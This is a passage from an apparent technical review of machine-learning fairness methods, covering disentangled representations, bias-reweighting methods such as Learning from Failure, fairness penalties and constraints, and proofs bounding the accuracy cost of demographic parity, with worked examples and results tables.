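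The first test of FFVAE used small artificial images of white shapes on a black background, sampled so that a shape's type correlated with its horizontal position. The task was to predict the position without relying on the type. FFVAE removed almost all of the gap in positive predictions between shape types and lost very little accuracy. The comparison methods were two VAEs trained without attribute labels and a version of FFVAE that used the labels but had no independence term. The researchers deleted the dimension most correlated with the attribute from each of these, but none reduced the gap by more than about 0.05.

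Real data were harder. The first task was to predict violent crime in 1,994 US neighbourhoods, with three correlated attributes, including the share of Black residents. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the alternatives, but not for every combination of attributes. The next task was to predict heavy makeup in CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, each labelled with 40 attributes. The attributes used in this test were sex, eyeglasses and being chubby. For men without eyeglasses, FFVAE was more accurate than an unlabelled VAE at every size of gap. For people who were neither chubby nor wearing eyeglasses, FFVAE produced no solution with a small gap.

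In a later comparison on CelebA, *README* (2020) found FFVAE fairer than three VAEs that don't use attribute labels, as measured by both equal opportunity and equalized odds. The paper's own method was fairer still, with similar accuracy. Using labels therefore does seem to help, but FFVAE has so far come close to complete success only on artificial shapes.

### Splitting a classifier's own representation

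A classifier does not need to rebuild its input, and some later methods drop the decoder. *Fairness by Learning Orthogonal Disentangled Representations* (Sarhan, Navab and colleagues, 2020) splits the output of a shared encoder into a target part and a sensitive part, and minimises the sum of four losses. The first is the error in predicting the label from the target part, and the second is the error in predicting the attribute from the sensitive part. The third applies the attribute classifier to the target part and is smallest when every attribute value gets the same probability, for instance 50% for each sex. The fourth pulls the two parts towards normal distributions whose means are perpendicular vectors, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1).

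Perpendicular centres don't make two variables independent, and Sarhan and colleagues describe them only as a proxy. The undecided classifier doesn't prove that the attribute has been removed either. It learns from the sensitive part, so it may fail on the target part merely because that part encodes the attribute differently. Sarhan and colleagues rightly tested the finished representation with a newly trained probe. They reported the best results to date on three of five datasets and comparable results on the other two. *Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (2022) later sought a similar separation using a contrastive loss, which trains a network by comparing examples, and cited the instability of adversarial learning as the reason.

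A current version of the idea works on large pretrained networks. Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, learn a mask that assigns each dimension of a representation either to a Fair Space, the only part the classifier receives, or to a Sensitive Space. For each dimension j, they measure how much its values vary among examples with the same label, Vⱼ(label), and among people in the same group, Vⱼ(group). They then compute

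bⱼ = Vⱼ(group) / ( Vⱼ(label) + Vⱼ(group) )

and keep the dimension in the Fair Space if the result, smoothed over batches, is above 0.5. Suppose a dimension has a variation of 2 within labels and 6 within groups. Its score is 0.75, so it stays, because its values follow the label more closely than the group. As the mask changes, the encoder also trains on a measure of statistical dependence called HSIC. One term lowers the dependence between the Fair Space and the attribute, and another raises the dependence between the Sensitive Space and the attribute.

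They tested the method on CelebA, with attractiveness as the label and sex as the attribute:

| | Gap in positive predictions (points) | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 52.8 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 45.9 | 84.9 |
| Dependence penalty on the whole representation | 26.6 | 80.7 |
| Mask, with no loss on the Sensitive Space | 22.2 | 80.1 |
| Full FairSplit | 18.3 | 80.4 |

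Average precision measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones. The dependence penalty alone produced most of the reduction in the gap, and the separate space narrowed it by a further 8 points with almost no additional loss of average precision. For each method in their main comparison, Shkabrii and colleagues chose the setting with the smallest gap among those that kept at least 95% of plain training's average precision on validation data. The table therefore shows how far each method can narrow the gap within that limit. Adversarial debiasing lost only a small part of the 5% allowed.

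The results on pretrained networks are perhaps more useful in practice. When Shkabrii and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer, a common image network, to predict from a face whether someone was at least 30, the gap between the sexes fell from 23.0 points to 9.5. They also froze three large networks and trained a small layer on top of each to find a Fair Space for one facial attribute. A new classifier then used this space to predict a different attribute, without any labels for sex. With DINOv2, one of the frozen networks, the gap was 9.1 points, compared with 23.5 for the same design with plain training.

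Shkabrii and colleagues also proved a bound on the difference between the groups' average outputs. The bound gets smaller as the Fair Space depends less on the attribute and as fewer dimensions are kept. It holds only for a linear classifier applied to the Fair Space, and a non-linear probe could still recover the attribute. When 30% of the attribute labels were missing, the CelebA gap was 28.0 points, still far smaller than with plain training, but when 30% were wrong, the benefit disappeared.

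### Why separation needs labels or assumptions

It would be convenient to skip the attribute labels and let a network discover the separate factors for itself. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible in general. Suppose two independent factors, skin tone u and lighting v, determine an image, and each follows a standard bell curve. Now define two new numbers:

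(u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2

The two new numbers are also independent and also follow standard bell curves. A decoder can recover u and v from them exactly and produce the same images, so no method that uses only images can determine which description is right. This matters for fairness because each new number has a correlation of magnitude 0.71 with skin tone, so deleting one leaves information about skin tone in the other. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution, which can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new number depends on every factor.

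Despite the proof, a method might still succeed on real data by exploiting structure in that data. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six unsupervised methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the strength of the penalty affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), an extended version of the study, adds that the scores used to measure disentanglement do not always agree.

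In most of the methods in the same experiments, a stronger penalty made the dimensions of the random draws less correlated but made those of the means, which people usually use as the representation, more correlated. Among the fair autoencoders, Louizos and colleagues had noticed that predicting from random draws helped with invariance. On CelebA, Creager and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the means were more accurate but had much larger gaps. Some of the apparent removal may therefore come from noise that hides the attribute.

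Even without a guarantee, more disentangled models might tend to be fairer. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, tested this on 12,600 models from the earlier study. The images came with a record of every factor, such as an object's shape, size and colour. For each model and each pair of factors, they used one factor as the label and the other as the attribute, then trained a classifier to predict the label from the representation, for a total of more than 90,000 classifiers. They measured unfairness as the average distance between the overall distribution of predictions and the distribution for each value of the attribute.

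Unfairness reached 15–25% on five of the seven datasets, even though label and attribute were independent in these data. This can happen when an attribute affects how hard the label is to see. For example, if a classifier can't make out the orientation of very small objects and predicts the most common one instead, its predictions depend on size even though orientation does not.

Five of six disentanglement scores were consistently correlated with lower unfairness. The strongest link was with DCI Disentanglement, which is high when each dimension helps predict only one factor. More accurate classifiers also tended to be fairer. When Locatello and colleagues compared the most accurate classifier with a randomly chosen one, the most accurate one was fairer 84.2% of the time. After they adjusted for accuracy, the link between disentanglement and fairness persisted but was weaker, and for several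 scores it disappeared on one or two datasets.

This is encouraging, but the test conditions differ considerably from those of a skewed dataset. The finding is a correlation that depends on which models the study included, and computing the scores requires a record of the true factors. Most importantly, the label and the attribute were independent. In a biased training set they are correlated, so relying on the attribute to predict the label improves accuracy on the training data. Choosing the most accurate model on similar data could therefore easily favour the more biased one.

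### Using easy examples to find an unlabelled bias

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) replaces attribute labels with the assumption that a harmful bias is easier to learn than the task. The assumption is based on tests with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit nearly always has its own colour. When 99% of the training images followed this rule, a network trained to recognise digits was right on only 50.3% of test images in which colour and digit were unrelated, against 96.4% after training on unbiased data. A network trained to recognise colours, with the digit as the potential shortcut, was right on 99.97%. Only colour worked as a shortcut, because it is easier to learn than shape.

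They also saw that networks learn a harmful bias early. The loss on bias-aligned examples dropped quickly to near zero, while the loss on bias-conflicting examples rose at first. Their method uses this difference in timing by training two networks side by side on the same batches.

One network is meant to become as biased as possible. Let p be the probability it gives to the correct label. Instead of the usual cross-entropy loss, −log p, it trains on the generalised cross-entropy:

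(1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q, which is small for examples the network finds hard. Under ordinary cross-entropy, a hard example with p = 0.01 pushes the network's output for the correct class about ten times as strongly as an easy one with p = 0.9. Under the generalised loss with q = 0.7, it pushes less than half as strongly as the easy one. The network therefore keeps improving at what it already does well, which early in training is mostly using the bias.

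The other network is the one the developer will use. It trains on ordinary cross-entropy (CE), but with a weight on each example:

W = CE(biased network) / [ CE(biased network) + CE(debiased network) ]

Suppose most zeros are red. For a red zero, the biased network might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 and the debiased network 0.60. For a green zero, the biased network might give the correct label 0.02 and the debiased network 0.30.

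| | Biased network's loss | Debiased network's loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red zero (bias-aligned) | −log 0.99 = 0.010 | −log 0.60 = 0.511 | 0.010 / 0.521 = 0.02 |
| Green zero (bias-conflicting) | −log 0.02 = 3.912 | −log 0.30 = 1.204 | 3.912 / 5.116 = 0.76 |

The green zero counts about 40 times as much as the red one. If 1% of the training images were like the green zero and the rest like the red one, the bias-conflicting images would account for about 29% of the total weight.

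On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting examples, the method raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 50.3% to 74.0%. With 0.5%, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 63.4%. At both levels it did better than Group DRO, which uses attribute labels to reduce the loss of the worst-off group. The gains depended on the biased network relying almost entirely on color. When Nam and colleagues trained that network with ordinary cross-entropy, it also partly learned the digits, and the debiased network's accuracy fell to 49.9%.

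On CelebA, the task was to predict hair colour, with sex as the unlabelled bias attribute. Accuracy on bias-conflicting faces rose from 52.5% to 81.2%, close to the 83.4% that Group DRO reached with attribute labels. When the task was to predict heavy makeup, it rose only from 33.8% to 45.5%. The approach assumes that the bias is easier to learn than the task and that some bias-conflicting examples exist. A developer without attribute labels would find it hard to check either assumption or to tune the method.

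### Recombining features

Giving more weight to a few examples doesn't add variety. If a training set has only a handful of bias-conflicting images, such as green zeros when most zeros are another colour, a network that sees them repeatedly may memorise them instead of learning what a zero looks like. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* by separately varying how many different bias-conflicting images were available and how often they appeared. Accuracy on Colored MNIST was 67.2% when the bias-conflicting images came from a set in which they made up 1% and were repeated until they filled half of every batch. It was 78.0% when the more varied bias-conflicting images from a 5% set made up only 1% of each batch.

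Their method creates new combinations of class and bias features from the plentiful bias-aligned examples. One encoder extracts the features that define the class, such as a digit's shape, and the other extracts the bias, such as its colour. They train much like the two networks in Learning from Failure, with the generalised loss for the bias encoder and a loss weighted by W for the class encoder. Each encoder has its own classifier, which receives both feature vectors, but the classifier's loss updates only the encoder it belongs to.

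Once the two kinds of feature are reasonably separate, the program shuffles the bias features within each batch. The shape features of a red 0 may then be paired with the colour features of a blue 1. The combination resembles the features of a blue 0, although no such image exists. The shape classifier must still output 0, while the colour classifier must output 1, the label of the image that supplied the colour. Most of the training data can thus be used to make bias-conflicting examples.

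The timing of the swaps affects accuracy. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting examples, training the two encoders without swaps gave an accuracy of 74.0%. Accuracy was 72.3% when swapping began at the start of training, because the features were still mixed, and 81.7% when it began after 10,000 steps.

Lee and colleagues compared their method with plain training, Learning from Failure and ReBias, an earlier method designed for colour and texture biases. They used the digits and Corrupted CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object in which each kind usually appears with its own distortion, such as frost. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test data.

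| Dataset and share of bias-conflicting examples | Plain training | Learning from Failure | ReBias | Feature swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 35.2% | 52.5% | 70.5% | 65.2% |
| Colored MNIST, 1% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 87.4% | 81.7% |
| Colored MNIST, 2% | 65.9% | 71.0% | 92.9% | 84.8% |
| Colored MNIST, 5% | 82.2% | 80.6% | 97.0% | 89.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 23.1% | 28.6% | 22.3% | 30.0% |
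| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% | 25.8% | 33.1% | 25.7% | 36.5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 2% | 30.1% | 39.9% | 31.7% | 41.8% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% | 39.4% | 50.3% | 43.4% | 51.1% |

Swapping beat Learning from Failure in every row, but by only 1 to 3 points on the photographs. ReBias was the best method on the digits, where its assumption about the bias was correct, but on the photographs it was no better than plain training when bias-conflicting examples were scarcest. Learning from Failure also did worse here than in Nam and colleagues' original tests. When 0.5% of the digits were bias-conflicting, it reached 52.5%, compared with 63.4% in the original tests, although plain training scored almost the same in both papers.

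In the test closest to a fairness problem, classifiers learned to tell young faces from old ones using photographs in which nearly all the women were young and nearly all the men were old. They were then tested only on old women and young men. Plain training classified 56.9% of these faces correctly, Learning from Failure 62.2% and feature swapping 63.9%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

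## Fairness constraints and penalties: the methods and their first tests

Adversarial training and disentanglement change what a network's representation contains, while fairness constraints and penalties act directly on a gap between groups, such as the difference in approval rates. Constraints and penalties still require a group label for each training example.

### The constrained problem

Write θ for the network's parameters and L(θ) for its average training loss. The constrained problem is

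minimise L(θ) subject to |gap(θ)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. A penalty adds the gap to the loss:

minimise L(θ) + λ |gap(θ)|

The limit ε is easy to interpret, since 0.05 means that approval rates may differ by up to five percentage points. The weight λ does not specify a gap, so the developer has to train several models to find out what gap each weight produces. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports one set of runs on the Adult data in which raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the gap in positive predictions from 6.7 percentage points to 2.8.

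Gradient descent can't solve either problem if the program computes the gap from actual decisions. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.5 or more and an applicant has a score of 0.46. A small change in θ may raise the score to 0.47, but the lender still rejects the applicant and the approval rate stays the same. The rate is flat almost everywhere and jumps when an applicant's score crosses the cut-off, so its gradient is zero or undefined.

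### Smooth substitutes for the gap

Practical methods therefore measure the gap on scores, which change smoothly with θ. Zafar and colleagues (2017) limited the covariance between group membership and distance from the decision boundary:

(1/n) Σ ( gᵢ − ḡ ) d(xᵢ)

Here gᵢ is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, ḡ is group A's share of the data, and d is positive for approved applicants and negative for rejected ones. The expression equals ḡ(1 − ḡ) times the difference between the groups' average distances. A closely related substitute, the gap in mean scores, uses the predicted probability s instead of the distance.

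Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) object in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* that constraints on correlation are weaker than the fairness measures they replace. Suppose half of group A score 0.80 and the other half 0.10, while everybody in group B scores 0.45. Both groups average 0.45, so score and group are uncorrelated, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 approves half of group A and nobody in group B.

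The Prejudice Remover, an older penalty, uses the mutual information between the prediction and the group:

Σ p(ŷ, g) log [ p(ŷ, g) / ( p(ŷ) p(g) ) ]

This is zero only if the two are independent. It is 0.042 for the loan model's decisions and would be 0.69 if the decision revealed the group completely. But to get a gradient, the program has to estimate these probabilities by averaging scores. With two possible outcomes, the result again depends only on each group's mean score.

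The kernel measure HSIC, which FairSplit applies to representations, can detect differences that the means hide. For two groups it can be written as

(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ ( gᵢ − ḡ )( gⱼ − ḡ ) k(sᵢ, sⱼ)

where k is a measure of similarity that is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. (If k were the product sᵢsⱼ, this would just be the square of the covariance between score and group.) The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty, proposed in December 2025, combines the average similarities in a different way:

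log( average k within A ) + log( average k within B ) − 2 log( average k between A and B )

In the example with equal means, HSIC is 0.047 and the Cauchy-Schwarz penalty is 1.29 when k is bell-shaped with width 0.25, so both detect the difference.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* proves that, for normal distributions, its measure is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and treats this as an advantage. That seems doubtful, because a measure that is never larger is also easier to make small. The experiments are better evidence, and the table gives their averages over ten runs on Adult, with sex as the sensitive attribute.

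| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Gap in positive predictions (points) | Gap in true-positive rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| Gap in mean scores | 82.4 | 1.3 | 20.2 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, on the representation | 81.9 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9 | 2.7 | 18.5 |
| Mutual information | 81.8 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

All five penalties nearly closed the gap in positive predictions but lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points. Four of them also widened the gap in true-positive rates, as can happen when base rates differ. The Cauchy-Schwarz penalty didn't, but it isn't clear why, since HSIC also compares whole distributions and still widened the gap.

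### Lagrange multipliers

A developer who wants a particular ε can let the program find the weight. The standard way is to give the constraint a Lagrange multiplier λ, which starts at zero and changes during training:

min over θ, max over λ ≥ 0: L(θ) + λ ( gap(θ) − ε )

The network takes steps that lower this expression, and after each step, or after several, the program updates the multiplier with a step size η:

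λ ← max( 0, λ + η ( gap − ε ) )

In the loan example the approval gap is 0.285. With ε = 0.05 and a step size of 2, the first update raises λ from 0 to 2 × 0.235 = 0.47, so the training loss now penalizes the gap. If the gap falls to 0.185, the next update raises λ to 0.74. If it then falls to 0.03, below the limit, λ drops to 0.70. A second multiplier does the same for gaps in the other direction.

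If training converges, either λ is zero and the constraint does not raise the loss, or the gap is exactly ε. The final value of the multiplier λ also measures how fast the loss would fall as ε is relaxed. If λ is 0.70, relaxing ε by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.007.

However, training may not settle. Like adversarial training, it is a two-player game, with the multiplier in the adversary's role. Suppose the lender could choose only between its current model, which has an error rate of 8.75%, and a model with no approval gap and an error rate of 18%. If the program picks the model with the lower sum of error and λ × gap, it picks the current model whenever λ is below about 0.32. It starts with the current model, and λ rises to 0.47. It then switches to the equal model, and λ falls by 0.10 per round, to 0.37 and then 0.27. The program then switches back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

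The program does not settle on either choice, but its average over a long run is stable. It picks the current model in 17.5% of rounds, which gives an average gap of 0.05, exactly the limit.

### Reduction to weighted classification

Agarwal and colleagues use this average as their classifier. In each round, their algorithm trains a classifier with the current multipliers, then raises the multipliers of the constraints that classifier violates. It keeps the classifiers from all rounds and draws one at random for each decision. In the example, the lender would use the current model for 17.5% of applicants and the equal model for the rest. The expected error rate is 16.4%, compared with 18% for the only single model that meets the constraint.

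The method is called a reduction because the training in each round is an ordinary classification problem with a weight on every example. Suppose λ = 0.47 and each wrong decision adds 1 to the loss. Since each group makes up half of the applicants, approving somebody in group A adds a further 2 × 0.47 = 0.94, and approving somebody in group B subtracts 0.94.

| Applicant | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Label and weight for training |
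|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, would repay | 0.94 | 1 | Approve, 0.06 |
| Group A, would default | 1.94 | 0 | Reject, 1.94 |
| Group B, would repay | −0.94 | 1 | Approve, 1.94 |
| Group B, would default | 0.06 | 0 | Reject, 0.06 |

The label is the decision with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. Some labels flip once λ exceeds 0.5. At λ = 0.74, the classifier learns to reject good borrowers in group A and approve defaulters in group B, with a weight of 0.48 on each of these examples. The costs show how a demographic parity constraint can lead to levelling down.

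The reduction works with any learning method that accepts weighted training examples, and it covers demographic parity, equalized odds and many other measures. Agarwal and colleagues compare each group with the overall average rather than with the other group. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) warns that the gap between two groups can therefore reach twice the bound the developer sets.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that the average comes close to the solution of the game after a limited number of rounds. They also bounded the violation on new data. This bound typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size, so it is ten times as large for a group with a hundredth of the examples. The proofs assume that every round produces the best possible classifier for its weights, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

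The random draw also means that two applicants with identical forms may receive opposite decisions. The lender has to store every intermediate model, which *FIFA* (2022) describes as less feasible for large networks. Agarwal and colleagues offer a simpler version that trains one classifier for each point in a grid of multipliers and keeps the best. That works for two groups, but with the four combinations of sex and race in Adult, the grid would need three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalized odds.

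The randomised version was tested on Adult, Compas, data on about 20,000 US law students and data on about 60,000 people from a Dutch census. Within statistical uncertainty, it matched or beat three alternatives: reweighting the data, relabelling the data and the output adjustment of Hardt and colleagues. On most of the datasets it could nearly eliminate disparities with little loss of accuracy, but on the Dutch census the error rate rose noticeably. The underlying classifiers were logistic regression and decision trees, so these results are little evidence of how the method performs on neural networks.

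### A benchmark with neural networks

Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, compared recent algorithms that estimate both the loss and the constraint from small samples. None comes with a guarantee that covers neural networks. They tested three main approaches:

- Stochastic Ghost solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find a direction that lowers the loss without breaking an approximation of the constraint. It combines the answers from four batches: a single example, a batch of random size, and the two halves of that batch.
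- SSL-ALM uses a multiplier, a penalty on the squared violation, and a smoothing term that pulls the parameters towards their recent average.
- The switching subgradient method checks the constraint on a batch. If the violation is small enough it takes a step to lower the loss, and otherwise it takes a step to reduce the violation.

The data were census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma. The network had two hidden layers and predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, with race (white or non-white) as the protected attribute. The constraint limited the difference between the groups' average losses, which is another smooth substitute. The table gives averages over ten runs on test data. The last column is the sum of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

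| | Error rate (%) | Gap in positive predictions | Sum of error-rate gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 21.5 | 0.097 | 0.176 |
| Penalty from the fairret library | 21.3 | 0.094 | 0.174 |
| Switching subgradient | 22.9 | 0.080 | 0.144 |
| SSL-ALM | 24.0 | 0.066 | 0.117 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 27.6 | 0.049 | 0.096 |

Kliachkin and colleagues judged SSL-ALM, with or without its smoothing term, the best compromise. Stochastic Ghost achieved the smallest gaps but varied most between runs. Its error rate is hard to justify, because a model that predicted a low income for everybody would have no gap and an error rate between about 21% and 31%, the shares of the non-white and white groups that earned over $50,000.

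The penalty had almost no effect in this comparison, but the result depends heavily on the penalty's weight. In a separate search for good settings, Kliachkin and colleagues found that validation loss rose from 0.42 at a weight of 2 to 0.54 at 3 and 0.68 at 4, close to the 0.7 of an untrained network. There were also signs in this search of the oscillation described above. With large step sizes for both the network and the multiplier and no smoothing, the average violation was 0.028, with a standard deviation of 0.062. Reducing the network's step size to a fifth lowered these to 0.007 and 0.008. Keeping the large steps but adding the smoothing term roughly halved the standard deviation.

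### Gaps estimated on small batches

Estimating a gap from a batch also introduces a bias. Suppose a model approves exactly 40% of each group. In a batch with 32 people from each group, chance alone makes the approval rates differ by about 0.10 on average, which is twice the limit of 0.05. With 512 from each group, the average difference is about 0.024. A penalty on the absolute or squared gap therefore pushes the network to correct differences that exist only in the batch, and the problem is worse when one group is rare.

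*Metrizing Fairness* (2022) proves that estimating its own penalty from a sample introduces such a bias. *Dr. FERMI* (2023) warns that simply running its algorithm on small batches fails to converge and may produce unfair models. It avoids this by rewriting the objective as a sum over individual examples, so that a batch gives the right gradient on average. SSL-ALM achieves something similar by estimating the size of the violation and its gradient from separate samples.

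A simpler solution is to use larger batches. In a test in *fairret* (2023) on data from 39,133 people, the average penalty over batches of about 1,024 was already close to the penalty on the full data. Very small batches gave mostly meaningless values because they didn't always include members of every group.

### Constraints met only on the training data

Larger batches don't help if the gap measured on the training data is misleading. In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues trained a large network to detect five conditions in about 223,000 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. They used penalties meant to equalise results for men and women. The table gives the difference in AUC between the sexes, averaged over the five conditions.

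| | Training data | Validation data (about 44,700 images) | Test data (234 images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.047 |
| Penalty for unequal losses | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.028 |
| Equalized odds penalty | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.087 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.076 |

With plain training, the network nearly memorised the training images. Its average AUC was about 0.95 on them and 0.75 on the validation images. A network that makes almost no errors on the training data has almost no gap in error rates between groups there, so a penalty on that gap has little to correct.

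Cherepanova and colleagues emphasise that two of the penalties widened the test gap. That evidence is weak, because the test set has only 234 images and an AUC for one sex and one condition is calculated from few patients. The validation figures are more reliable, and they suggest that the penalties made little difference either way.

Their face recognition results are stronger evidence. The networks trained on photographs of 9,177 people and were tested on 9,177 photographs of 1,000 others. Penalizing unequal losses between the sexes reduced the gap on the training data, but the validation and test gaps stayed close to those of plain training. Another experiment required a wider separation between the faces of different women. The accuracy gap fell from 6.3 points to 1.4 on new photographs of people from the training data, but rose from 4.2 points to 8.1 on people the network had never seen.

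Reducing one gap can also widen another. For consolidation, one of the five conditions, the penalty for unequal losses cut the test gap between the sexes from 0.088 to 0.016, but differences between age groups grew. Cherepanova and colleagues suggest that large networks are flexible enough to satisfy a constraint by shifting errors onto a group that the constraint doesn't cover.

### Attempts to make constraints carry over

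Cherepanova and colleagues tried to avoid the effects of memorisation by computing the penalty on a held-out set, but the test gaps still grew, probably because the network then overfitted the penalty on that set. Training on whichever sex currently had the higher loss didn't help with the X-rays either. Randomly mislabelling 30% of the men's photographs reduced the gap in face recognition from 4.6 points to 3.0 and raised women's accuracy by 0.8 points, but mislabelling had erratic effects on the X-rays.

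Preventing the network from memorising its data has worked better. In *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) studied MinDiff, a penalty in Google's TensorFlow software that compares the distributions of scores among positive cases. The task was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where few blond people are men. MinDiff reduced the gap in false-negative rates from 49 points to 37 in a small network, but only from 43 to 42 in the largest. The large network's training loss had reached zero, so the training data had no gap left for MinDiff to reduce. Veldanda and colleagues point out that this problem affects penalties on errors but not penalties for violating demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier violates when base rates differ.

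They then combined MinDiff with methods that limit overfitting. One was early stopping, which ends training when the validation loss begins to rise. Another, called flooding, replaces the task loss L with

|L − b| + b

When the loss L falls below a chosen level b, flooding reverses the gradient's sign so that training pushes the loss back up and it never reaches zero. To compare the results, Veldanda and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each sex that brought the gap within 10 points, then measured the error rate. For the largest network, the error rate was 5.8% with plain training, 6.1% with MinDiff alone, and 4.7% with MinDiff plus either early stopping or flooding.

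That is a clear improvement, but some of it may not come from MinDiff, because the published comparison has no plain network with early stopping or flooding. Raising the weight on MinDiff with early stopping in place lowered the error further, from 5.5% to 4.7%, so early stopping doesn't explain all of the improvement. The best choice also depends on the data. On a set of bird photographs, early stopping and a penalty on large parameters helped much more than flooding, which helped only slightly. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) instead applies the constraint only to the last layer, which leaves far fewer parameters with which to overfit it.

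The most recent remedy enforces the constraint when the model makes its predictions. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) adds a final layer that replaces a batch of scores with the closest scores that satisfy the constraint. If group A averages 0.56, an equally large group B averages 0.275 and the largest allowed gap, ε, is 0.05, the layer lowers every score in A by 0.1175 and raises every score in B by the same amount. The network trains with this layer in place, so it learns to make good predictions after the correction.

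Troxell and colleagues tested the layer on CelebA, where the task was to recognise smiles and the constraint covered race and sex. With one of their five networks, accuracy was 91.8% with the layer, 88.8% when they applied the same correction only after training, and 50.1%, no better than guessing, when they used penalties. The comparison puts penalties at a disadvantage, because the permitted gap was only 0.001 and they chose the weights to satisfy it almost regardless of accuracy. A network can always satisfy such a constraint by giving everybody the same score. When they chose more moderate weights on 32 artificial datasets, the networks trained with penalties broke the constraint in 11 cases, and in 7 of those the gap was about seven times the limit or more.

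The layer's guarantee covers average scores, so approval rates can still differ. The layer also requires each person's group when the decision is made, which is as awkward in lending as separate cut-offs are. It corrects whole batches, so an applicant's score depends on who else is in the batch. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues replace the strict limit with a multiplier that they update as predictions are made. The guarantee then holds only on average over a long series of batches.

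## What proofs say about the cost in accuracy

When a debiasing method loses accuracy in an experiment, the method may be poor or the loss may be unavoidable. Several proofs help distinguish these cases. They apply to all three families of methods because they concern what a classifier achieves, regardless of how it was trained.

### The base-rate bound

Suppose 600 of the 1,000 applicants in group A would repay a loan, compared with 300 of the 1,000 in group B, and the lender must approve the same number, k, from each group. If k is below 600, the lender turns away at least 600 − k people in group A who would repay. If k is above 600, it approves at least k − 600 who will default. Either way, it makes at least |600 − k| mistakes in group A and, by the same reasoning, at least |k − 300| in group B. These add up to at least 300 for any k, so accuracy over the 2,000 decisions can't exceed 85%.

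Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved the general result. Write π for a group's base rate, e for its error rate and r for the rate of positive predictions that the groups share. In each group, π − r equals the share of false negatives minus the share of false positives. The error rate is the sum of those two shares, so it is at least |π − r|. Therefore

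e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − r| + |r − π_B| ≥ |π_A − π_B|

A lender who knew exactly who would repay could reach this limit with any k from 300 to 600.

| Approvals in each group | Mistakes in group A | Mistakes in group B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | none | 300 defaulters approved | 85% |
| 450 | 150 good borrowers rejected | 150 defaulters approved | 85% |
| 300 | 300 good borrowers rejected | none | 85% |

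At least one group has an error rate of 15% or more, and all the errors may fall on one group. With groups of equal size, every row has the same accuracy. But if group B made up only 10% of applicants, the most accurate choice would be to approve 60% of each group. Overall accuracy would then be 97%, with an error rate of 30% in group B and 0% in group A.

Zhao and Gordon showed that the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in base rates minus the difference in approval rates. If the base rates differ by 0.30 and the lender allows a gap of 0.05 in approval rates, the minimum sum falls from 0.30 to 0.25, and the average of the two error rates is at least 12.5%. They proved a similar bound for representations, which subtracts the best possible adversary's score, as LAFTR defines it, from the difference in base rates. If that score is 0.10, no classifier that uses the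 representation can bring the sum below 0.20.

The bound limits accuracy itself and doesn't directly measure the loss compared with plain training. *Provably Fair Representations* (McNamara, Ong and Williamson, 2017) gives base rates of 0.308 for men and 0.111 for women in the Adult training data, where 67% of the people are men. With perfect information, a classifier could achieve demographic parity on this data with an overall error of 6.5%, all of it among women. Plain training already has an error rate of about 14%, so the bound can't explain why the penalties in the previous section lost another 2 to 4 points.

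An imperfect model may also be able to reduce the gap with little loss of accuracy by changing its least certain decisions. Rejecting an applicant with a 55% chance of repaying adds only 0.10 to the expected number of mistakes, while rejecting one with a 90% chance adds 0.80. When McNamara and colleagues removed more and more information about the attribute from Adult and Compas, prediction error rose only slightly, especially on Adult. They suggest this happens when other inputs, uncorrelated with the attribute, predict the label well.

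### What each kind of invariance guarantees

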